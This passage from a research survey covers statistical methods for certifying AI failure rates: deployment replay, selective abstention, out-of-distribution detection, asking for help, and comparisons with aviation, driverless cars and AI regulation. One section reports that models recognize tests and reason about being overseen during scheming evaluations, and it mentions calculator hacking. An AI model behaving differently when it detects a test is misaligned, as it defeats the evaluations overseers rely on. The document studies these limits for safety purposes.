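The sample could have been wrong because the replay didn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs, or because users changed what they asked. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic. Any difference between the rates in that replay and the model's actual rates must come from the simulation, apart from sampling error, and any difference between replays of old and new traffic must come from the users. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects a difference between its replay software and the software that serves users, and says it has since fixed this.

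This is encouraging, since a developer can improve a simulation more easily than it can predict users. To allow for a factor of 2.5, a developer could certify 0.04 percent on old traffic and claim 0.1 percent on new traffic, which takes 7,488 clean trials instead of 2,995. But 2.5 is the largest error in one launch, and the error in the next launch could be larger.

Replay also misses rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. New kinds of failure are even harder to find, because the automatic search has to detect them without knowing what to look for. The evidence that it can is one past case, the first appearance of calculator hacking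 in GPT-5.1, and that behavior was common.

Outside auditors can't see private traffic, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. With 100,000 of these conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of comparisons.

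Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors were about 37 times as large in the categories most connected with agents. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were a single greeting. Public logs therefore seem useful for a rough check of ordinary chat but not for certifying an agent.

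### Models that can tell a test from real use

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. Most of these judgments seemed to be based on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

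Such recognition can invalidate a guarantee even when the test questions are a perfect random sample of real ones. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of questions in real use but never fails when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes every test, it will pass all 3,000 trials, and the upper bound on its failure rate calculated from them will be 0.10 percent, a tenth of the true rate.

The exchangeability assumption fails here. A case includes everything the model receives, such as the question, the formatting, the standing instructions and the available tools. If 3,000 test cases and one real case were exchangeable, a failure would be equally likely in any of the 3,001 positions, but in this example it can occur only in the real case. Importance weights can't correct for this, because no test case represents real use if every test contains a telltale feature that no real conversation has.

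A test can still estimate the failure rate in real use when the model sometimes recognizes tests, as long as it is equally likely to mistake real use for a test. If the model in the example took a random 5 percent of each for tests, it would fail on 0.95 percent of each, and a test of 3,000 questions would turn up about 28 failures. Replayed traffic is attractive mainly because it can make these rates of suspicion similar. But similar rates don't prove that replayed and real conversations are alike in other ways. The large error on calculator hacking, for example, came mostly from differences between replay and real use.

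A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice it unprompted or act on it. On SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 labeled every run as a test when asked, but its reasoning during the runs never mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment. In tests designed to tempt models into scheming, its reasoning mentioned that possibility in 27 percent of runs, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. It reasoned more generally about how it was being overseen in 62 percent of the scheming test runs. A monitoring model rated the average influence of that reasoning on its decisions at about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with below 0.1 in real conversations. These ratings are one model's judgments about another model's reasoning, so they suggest that recognizing a test changes behavior but don't measure by how much.

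### Agents and new abilities

Replaying logged conversations produces only one new response per conversation, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the result of each becomes part of its next input. If a new agent opens a file that the old one ignored, the logs don't contain the inputs that follow. A guarantee that limits the failure rate per response can also allow a high failure rate per task. If each step has a 0.1 percent chance of failure, an agent that takes 200 independent steps has an 18 percent chance of failing at least once.

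Testers can instead count a whole task as one case. They sample the user's request and the initial state of the files from past use, and treat everything that happens afterward as part of the outcome. But the agent needs a system to act on during the test, and running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to coding agents, using a third model to distinguish real continuations of each task from simulated ones. The third model initially mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results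 and read-only network services. The original run is less useful when the new agent acts very differently, which is also when testers know least about what it will do.

Replaying an old model's conversations does little to test abilities that only the new model has. If the old model couldn't make payments, its users had little reason to ask for them, so their conversations give the new model few chances to make a bad one. Williams and colleagues therefore warn that their results do not show that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

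A developer can test payments separately, with a distribution that testers write, and combine the two bounds. If the failure probability is at most 0.1 percent for old uses and 1 percent for payments, and payments make up at most 5 percent of requests, then the overall failure probability is at most

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.145%.

The developer has to guess the 5 percent before release but can check it soon afterward by counting requests, without grading any answers. The 1 percent is harder to check because the developer has to grade the answers to a random sample of real payment requests. Until then, it depends on the testers' guess about how people will ask for payments.

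## Can a system recognize unfamiliar inputs and abstain?

When testers can't predict what users will ask, the system may be able to limit harm by abstaining on cases it is likely to get wrong. It can decline to answer, hand the case to a person or switch to a safe fallback. A guarantee for such a system has to bound both the errors among the cases it answers and the number of cases it abstains on.

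### Answering only when a score is high enough

In selective prediction, a system computes a confidence score for each case and answers only if the score is above a threshold. C. K. Chow studied the idea for character recognition in the 1950s and analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. If the designer knows the true probabilities, the best rule is to abstain whenever the chance of an error exceeds a fixed limit, which depends on how undesirable it is to abstain.

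Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 240 of them wrong, with these results by level of confidence:

| Confidence | Questions | Wrong answers | Share answered if the threshold is just below this level | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 12 | 40% | 3.0% |
| Medium | 300 | 48 | 70% | 8.6% |
| Low | 300 | 180 | 100% | 24.0% |

A developer who wants at most 10 percent errors would have the system answer questions at the high and medium levels and abstain on the other 30 percent. But with 60 errors in 700 answers, the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson upper bound is about 10.5 percent, slightly too high to certify the target.

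El-Yaniv and Wiener analyzed a much stricter rule in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). Their system answers only when every classifier that fits the training data gives the same answer. If the true rule is one of those classifiers, the system never makes an error, but it may abstain on most inputs.

### The least a system must abstain

Let μ be the error rate over all cases, α the target among answered cases, and a the share of cases on which the system abstains. The answered cases contribute at most α(1 − a) to μ. The others contribute at most a, even if the system would have got every one of them wrong. So μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a, and therefore

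a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies this to a 72-billion-parameter model that extracts names from news articles. The model's error rate is 24 percent, so to meet a target of 10 percent it must abstain on at least 15.6 percent of cases (0.14/0.90). A 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42 percent must abstain on at least 35.6 percent.

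No score and no amount of calibration data can lower this floor. A system can reach it only if every answer it withholds would have been wrong. The model in the table also has an error rate of 24 percent, but it would have answered 120 of its 300 low-confidence questions correctly, so it abstains on about twice as many cases as the floor requires.

### How well does this work for language models?

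Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets, using several confidence scores and error targets from 5 to 20 percent, for a total of 716 configurations. For each one, Kotte looked for a threshold that could be certified with 90 percent confidence. The paper calls the method conformal risk control, but it works like the ordered version of Learn then Test.

The simplest statistical bound certified 51 of the 716 configurations, and the best one, based on e-values, certified 80. All but eight of those 80 were among the 88 configurations whose losses varied least. Most of the other configurations had base error rates far above their targets. Raising the target to 40 percent helped only somewhat. The best bound then certified 28 percent of configurations for extracting names and 13 percent for answering questions. The certificates were reliable. Over five random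 splits of the data, only one of 409 certified configurations exceeded its target on the test set.

Poor scores are part of the problem. The table shows AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Names in news | Trivia | Science and math, multiple choice | Structured records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
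| Gap between the two most probable tokens | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The best score on seven of the eight datasets measured whether the model's answers agreed when it was asked the same question repeatedly. This takes several times as much computation and misses errors that the model makes every time.

Thresholds also transferred badly. In 16 tests, Kotte set a threshold on one dataset and used it on a related one, for example from trivia to questions typed into a search engine. The error rate among answered cases exceeded the 10 percent target in 14 of the tests. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive, also failed in 14, at every step size tried. The new datasets had base error rates of 40 to 84 percent, so any method that met the target would have had to abstain on at least 33 to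 82 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

A better step size would not have fixed this. Kotte proves that a system that learns only from the cases it answers can't guarantee a limit on its error rate for those cases under arbitrary shift, unless it never answers. After a week of abstaining, its records would look the same whether the unanswered questions had become easy or were still hard, so it couldn't tell when it was safe to resume. A monitor that also received the correct answers to the unanswered questions violated none of the 16 targets, because it certified no threshold for any of them. On datasets where the target was feasible, it answered 65 to 97 percent of cases.

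### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors test whether an input looks like the training data, not whether the model's answer is right. Some use the model's outputs, such as its highest class probability or an "energy" score that combines its raw scores for all classes. Others measure how far the model's internal representation of an input is from those of the training cases, using either the nearest few cases or the mean and covariance of each class.

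A developer can easily guarantee that a detector rejects few ordinary inputs, say at most 5 percent, by setting its threshold on calibration data, as in conformal prediction. The developer cannot guarantee a similar limit on the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through, because nobody has a sample that covers every kind of unfamiliar input.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) asks whether a method that trains only on ordinary data can approach the best possible performance for every distribution of unfamiliar inputs. No method can if unfamiliar inputs can overlap with ordinary ones, because the best decision about an input that could come from either source depends on how common it is in each, and ordinary data give no information about the other source. The paper also proves that, even without overlap, detection in this sense is impossible for many standard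 classes of models when the number of possible inputs is unlimited. It becomes possible under restrictions, such as a finite set of inputs and a rich enough class of models.

False alarms are a practical problem even for a good detector. If it flags 90 percent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 percent of ordinary ones, and 1 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, then 10,000 inputs produce 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Many of the correct alarms will also be unnecessary, since a model may handle an unfamiliar dialect well. Attackers make detection harder. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that bypassed all ten methods it examined for detecting adversarial inputs.

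### Guarantees for arbitrary new inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a guarantee is still possible with stronger assumptions about the right answers. In their framework, PQ learning, the learner gets labeled cases from an ordinary distribution P and unlabeled inputs from any other distribution Q. It returns a classifier and a rule for when to abstain. With confidence 1 − δ, both of these probabilities are small:

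- the chance that a case from Q gets a wrong answer, as opposed to a right answer or none;
- the chance that the system abstains on a case from P.

Nothing limits abstention on Q itself, since abstaining on every new input may be the right thing to do if none resembles the old ones. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labeled cases.
2. Search for another classifier from the same class that agrees with h on all the training cases but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new inputs.
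3. Abstain wherever the two disagree. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such classifier.

The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and that h makes no training errors, so the true rule agrees with h on the training cases. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, the true rule would be a classifier of the kind sought in step 2, and the search would not have stopped.

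This works even if an attacker who knows h picks the new inputs. If the attacker submits one failing question thousands of times, it makes up a large share of the new inputs, so the algorithm must abstain on it. But the algorithm has to see the whole batch of inputs before it decides, so it suits a nightly review of images better than a live conversation.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data. For the simplest classes, with a VC dimension of 1, the theorem limits errors to about 19 percent with 10,000 labeled cases and as many unlabeled ones, and to about 2 percent with a million of each. A limit of 0.1 percent would require about 670 million of each. Some of this requirement is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that halving the combined rate of errors and abstentions can require four times as much data, compared with about twice as much when the distribution doesn't change.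 If the best classifier in the class is wrong on 1 percent of cases from each distribution, no method can in general achieve a combined rate below the order of 10 percent, the square root of 1 percent.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole distribution

Rejectron relies on a subroutine for finding the classifier with the fewest errors, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) makes the task easier by letting the learner reject the new distribution as a whole. If the learner accepts, its error on the new distribution must be at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner must accept with the same confidence, so it can't satisfy the definition by always rejecting.

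The main method compares moments, which are averages of products of the input's features. If the moments of the new inputs differ from those of the training distribution, the learner rejects them. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the answer. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. When the moments match, two polynomials close on the training inputs are also close on the new ones. The method also requires the true rule to lie between two polynomials that are close to each other.

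The two frameworks compare as follows:

| | PQ learning | Testable learning with distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For each input | For the whole distribution |
| True rule | Unchanged, and in a known class | The same, or else the error limit grows with λ, the lowest combined error of any one classifier on both distributions |
| Training inputs | Any distribution | Gaussian or uniform, for the efficient methods |
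| Computation | Efficient only with a subroutine that is often NP-hard | Fast for some simple classes, exponential for others |

The fast cases include halfspaces that pass through the origin, which classify an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Monotone rules, in which switching on a feature can never turn a yes into a no, are at the slow extreme. For these rules, ordinary learning takes on the order of 2^√d steps for d features, while testable learning needs on the order of 2^d. With 100 features, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps versus 10³⁰.

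*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. The running time is polynomial for a network with one hidden layer of smooth units, provided the training inputs are suitably bounded. The running time rises steeply with depth, and the theory is far from covering today's language models.

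Allowing the learner to reject whole distributions does not make the problem easier in general. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions on the training distribution, any efficient testable learner can be converted into an efficient PQ learner. Each time the testable learner rejects, it has found a difference between old and new inputs, which the conversion uses to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions, the testable learner accepts, so its classifier is safe to use. In others, nearly all inputs are new, so the system abstains. The remaining regions contain so few new inputs that errors there hardly matter.

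As a result, learning halfspaces in this setting is at least as hard as a problem that computer scientists have long failed to solve efficiently. The paper also gives an efficient method for halfspaces that works if the learner can ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the new data.

Both frameworks require a known class of rules that contains the true rule or a good approximation of it. That is a natural assumption for a simple classifier, but nobody can name a class that contains a rule for answering every medical question correctly and is still small enough for these bounds to be useful.

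### Watching a whole stream

A single input may look normal even when the stream as a whole has changed. Conformal test martingales, which Vovk and collaborators introduced in 2003, detect such changes by betting against exchangeability. A monitor scores how strange each new case is, then computes the share of cases so far that are at least as strange. If the cases are exchangeable and the monitor breaks ties at random, these shares are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

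A bettor starts with $1 and bets that small shares will come up too often. The money doubles when the share is at most 0.1 and shrinks to 8/9 of its value otherwise. This bet is fair for an exchangeable stream, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so such a stream has at most a 5 percent chance of ever bringing the money to $20. If the stream changes when the betting starts, so that 30 percent of cases have shares of at most 0.1, the money typically reaches $20 after about 24 cases.

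A later change takes longer to detect because the bettor loses about 3.6 percent per case on an ordinary stream. After 1,000 ordinary cases, the bettor would need nearly 300 strange ones to get back to $1. Regularly restarting the bet fixes this, but every restart brings another chance of a false alarm. An alarm shows only that the stream has changed. If the scores use inputs alone, the monitor needs no labels, but it can't detect a change in the right answers.

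Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use similar bets to control errors directly. In their example, a hospital's contract requires that no more than 5 percent of the answers a model releases be flagged by an automatic verifier, at every moment and not just on average over time. For each confidence threshold, the method bets against the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit. It then uses the most permissive threshold whose bet has won enough. This works even if the hospital keeps retraining the model, as long as the pattern of errors is stable enough and higher confidence goes with fewer errors.

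The theorem allows some excess over 5 percent, which shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of released answers. After 100 answers, this excess can be on the order of 10 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak in the early period that the contract is supposed to protect. The verifier must also check the answers that the system withholds. If its verdict arrives before an answer is released, the hospital could block every flagged answer, so the method seems most useful when verdicts come later. Khosravi and Huo note that the method doesn't protect against harms that the verifier can't recognize.

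### Asking for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult a person. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls, one metal and one plastic. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability, and conformal prediction keeps the plausible ones. If only one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

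If the set contains a right action with probability 1 − α and the person always recognizes it, the robot's plan is right with at least that probability. For tasks with several steps, the method calibrates on whole sequences, so the guarantee covers the entire task. KnowNo handles ambiguous instructions well, but its guarantee assumes that new tasks are exchangeable with the calibration tasks. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the language model may assign all its confidence to one wrong action, in which case the robot won't ask the person for help.

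*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that may face any sequence of inputs and can't safely learn by trial and error. In each round, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, but the agent never observes this probability. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities over all rounds. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

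The central assumption is that knowledge transfers between similar inputs. If the mentor would take action π(x) on input x, then using the action for another input x′ instead changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

This is not enough by itself. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own right action. An agent that acts for a million rounds and asks 1,000 times learns about at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. With L = 1, these mistakes can carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so catastrophe is almost certain, although the mentor would never have caused one. Plaut and colleagues prove in general that an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe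 in the worst case.

Success becomes possible if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. The agent then follows a standard learning algorithm but asks whenever the current input is too far from every input on which the mentor took the proposed action. The learning algorithm limits how often the agent is wrong, and asking about distant inputs limits how much harm each mistake can do. Over T rounds with n-dimensional inputs, regret is at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions at most on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from logarithms. Both the regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero as T grows, but slowly if n is large. For a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms:

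| Dimensions | Share of rounds in which the agent asks | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

The internal representations of language models have thousands of dimensions, so for them these bounds guarantee practically nothing within any realistic time.

A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to agents that must also do useful work where some actions are irreversible. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same situation, so an agent that ruins its situation early doesn't count as successful just because it makes the best of it afterward. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are weak in high dimensions and suggest that starting with existing data could improve them. Their method must also measure distances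 between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

### When abstaining does not help

Abstention makes the whole system safer only if the fallback is safer than the model on the cases it takes over. If the model abstains on a share a of cases, fails on a share e of the rest, and the fallback fails on a share h, the overall failure rate is

(1 − a)·e + a·h.

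In the medical study described at the start, the best system made potentially severe errors in 2.9 percent of cases, while doing nothing was potentially severe in 37 percent. Suppose that system declined to answer 30 of 1,000 cases, including 15 in which it would have made such errors. Its own errors would fall from 29 to 14. If nobody else helped those 30 patients and 37 percent of them came to harm, that would add about 11 failures and cancel most of the benefit. A surgical robot in the middle of an operation may have no safe way to stop.

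People can be a better fallback, but there may be too few of them. To bring a failure rate of 2.9 percent down to 0.1 percent among answered cases, a system must abstain on at least 2.8 percent. For 40 million health questions a day, that is 1.1 million questions. With a perfect score, reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 11,700 people working eight-hour days. An imperfect score would require more, and an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers by sending many strange inputs. Reviewers who have to hurry will make more mistakes, which raises h when the system depends on them most.

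High-confidence failures are harder to handle because a threshold only removes cases with low confidence scores. In Kotte's tests, the models' average reported confidence ranged from 74 to 97 percent, while their error rates ranged from 3 to 80 percent. Calibration can correct general overconfidence, but not a rare error that gets the same score as many correct answers.

A capable model might also behave differently when it recognizes a test. If it never fails on the calibration cases, calibration will produce a threshold that accepts every answer. A separate detector that uses only the inputs doesn't depend on the model's reported confidence, but it helps only if the inputs that lead to failure look unusual.

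## Where do safety rules already rely on probabilistic claims?

Civil aviation has used numerical limits on failure since the 1960s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts the possible failures of an airliner's systems by severity and sets a lower limit for each step up. These are the limits in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), as average probabilities per flight hour:

| Severity | Typical effect on people | Highest allowed probability |
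|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

The limit of one in a billion applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole airplane. The figure dates from the certification of Concorde. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in the airplane's systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that systems should cause a severe accident at most once in 10 million hours. Checking that total directly was impractical, so they assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The FAA has kept the figure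 because airplanes designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

### How engineers argue for one in a billion

Nobody can test an airliner for billions of hours, so engineers combine the failure rates of components, which are high enough to measure. Suppose an airplane can fly with either of two control channels, and each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit.

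Shared causes can make this calculation wrong. If one failure in 1,000 comes from something that disables both channels, such as a fire, the airplane loses both about once in 100 million hours, ten times the allowed rate. Hidden faults can increase the risk even more. If one channel can fail unnoticed and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, it is out of order 0.5 percent of the time on average, and the airplane loses both channels about once in 20 million hours, 50 times the allowed rate. Manufacturers therefore have to look for shared causes and account for how long a fault can stay hidden.

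The FAA does not rely on the calculation alone. It acknowledges that data on component failures are rarely precise, and may accept a result up to three times the catastrophic limit. But it also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and manufacturers can't dismiss one as unforeseeable just because its probability is low. Even a calculated probability below one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Some emergency evacuation equipment has no probability limit because the FAA could not define suitable scenarios for testing it, so in effect there was no reference distribution. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

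Nuclear regulators use a similar number for a whole plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one event in 10,000 years of operation, or about one in 88 million hours. A hundred reactors that just met it would average one such event per century. Aviation's total for 100 catastrophic failure conditions is about nine times as high, at one in 10 million hours, although the limit for each condition is much lower.

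### Why software has no failure rate

Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from mistakes in its design. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) stated that it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors remaining in a finished program. The FAA therefore excluded software from the probability calculations and referred manufacturers to a development standard, DO-178.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes DO-178B, the 1992 version of the guidelines for aircraft software. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is Level A and must meet 66 objectives for planning, reviewing, testing and documentation. Level B has 65 objectives, Level C has 57 and Level D has 28. People independent of the development team must check that some of these objectives are met.

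It is not obvious why meeting more objectives should lower the failure rate. Rushby favors an answer from Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, which is that good development raises the probability that the software will never cause a safety failure. If that probability is θ, and flawed software would fail at rate r, the expected failure rate is

(1 − θ) · r.

Suppose about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure show that r is at most one in 100,000 hours. An assessor then needs a θ of 99.99 percent to reach one in a billion. This value of θ is a judgment about the development process, and no test of the program can confirm it.

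Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error, and that most software errors come from wrong requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software did what its requirements specified. Rushby also suggests that standards work in aviation partly because airplanes change slowly and the industry investigates every accident. The last two versions of DO-178 came out twenty years apart, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

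In its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants for statistical guarantees in the form of generalization bounds with an ε and a δ. It notes that these bounds are often too loose for large neural networks and suggests using a separate test set in the meantime. The guidance does not cover systems that keep learning in use. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

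Such bounds are still far from one in a billion. A network that passes a test of 3,000 images has an upper bound of 0.1 percent on its error rate per image. At ten images a second, that allows 36 errors an hour. The rest of the system, for example an independent check on the network's output, has to prevent those errors from causing an accident.

### Driverless cars

Automated driving has produced the best data on how a learned system performs in public. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault:

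| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 83–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals here are calculated from Waymo's mileage and crash rates with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They don't account for uncertainty in the human rates. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because it is based on only about three crashes, compared with the about 50 that human drivers would have had.

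Results for single cities can mislead. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it has driven 5.4 million miles. By the rule of three, having no serious crashes over that distance gives an upper bound of 0.56 per million miles, more than twice the human rate of 0.23. In Los Angeles, 51.8 million miles without a serious crash give a bound of 0.06, well below the human rate of 0.15.

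The choice of human baseline matters at least as much as the sample size. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. The human rate of injury crashes is 7.25 per million miles in San Francisco but 2.42 in Los Angeles, so a national average would be a poor comparison.

Several objections remain:

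- The police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 percent instead of 82.
- The human drivers include drunk and distracted people and those in older cars. The comparison shows an improvement on current driving, not on a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo has studied stricter baselines separately.
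- Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, because the human mileage data are annual averages.
- Waymo changes its software over time, so the totals describe a series of systems and not one fixed system.

Waymo publishes the analysis itself, but the crashes come from reports that federal rules require, so outsiders can check them.

The reductions are too large for these objections to explain easily. Their size varies by type of crash, and rear-end crashes with an airbag deployment were only 42 percent less frequent than for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers the first 56.7 million miles, found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 types of crash. Some of these types are rare, so an increase in them could have gone undetected.

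The mileage is still too low to show that the death rate is below the national rate. Even with no fatal crashes, 220.6 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, above the national rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used.

### Rules for general-purpose AI

The main European rules for general-purpose AI set no comparable limit. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its provisions for the most advanced models are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers "systemic" risks such as large-scale misuse. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each such risk. The estimate may be a numerical range or a word such as "moderate".

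Developers decide whether a risk is acceptable using tiers defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and may also include estimates of risk. Developers must also leave a safety margin, for example because tests may not have revealed a model's full abilities. They may release the model only if they judge all the risks acceptable. The provisions on estimating and accepting risk set no maximum probability of harm. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must fix it in advance, so they can't relax it just before a release.

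Developers' own frameworks also set thresholds without probabilities. In a template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the unacceptable tier for cyberattacks is a model that can carry out sophisticated attacks autonomously, with no probability given. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 0 percent for stating its risk tolerance as a numerical severity and probability. The framework defines severe harm numerically, as death or injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no probability for any specific risk.

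California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The law describes the probability only in words, as a "foreseeable and material risk". OpenAI's replay study reported forecast and measured rates of misbehavior per 100,000 responses, but none of these rates was a limit.

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes them for using different baselines. Total risk can also grow unnoticed through small increases if each model is compared only with the one before. If each model's risk is 10 percent higher than the previous model's, ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6.

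### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) lists its parts as claims, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions. Under the Code of Practice, developers must produce something similar before releasing a model. They must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

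Suppose a developer claims that an assistant gives a dangerous answer to at most one question in 100,000. Testing this directly with 90 percent confidence takes about 230,000 questions without a failure. The developer could instead split the claim in two:

1. The model writes a dangerous answer to at most 0.1 percent of questions. This takes 2,995 clean trials at 95 percent confidence.
2. A filter misses at most 1 percent of the dangerous answers. This takes 299 dangerous answers, all of which the filter must catch, again at 95 percent confidence.

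Multiplying the two limits gives one in 100,000. By the union bound, both limits hold with at least 90 percent confidence. The total is about 3,300 trials, a seventieth of the number the direct test requires.

This reduction in testing depends on a non-statistical argument. A model that passes all 2,995 trials produces no dangerous answers to test the filter on, so the 299 examples must come from elsewhere, such as a red team or an altered model. The developer then has to explain why the filter would catch the model's own rare failures as often as it catches these examples, much as an aircraft manufacturer has to explain why two channels won't fail together. Other parts of the case, such as who can use the model and how quickly the developer can withdraw it, may not be quantified at all.

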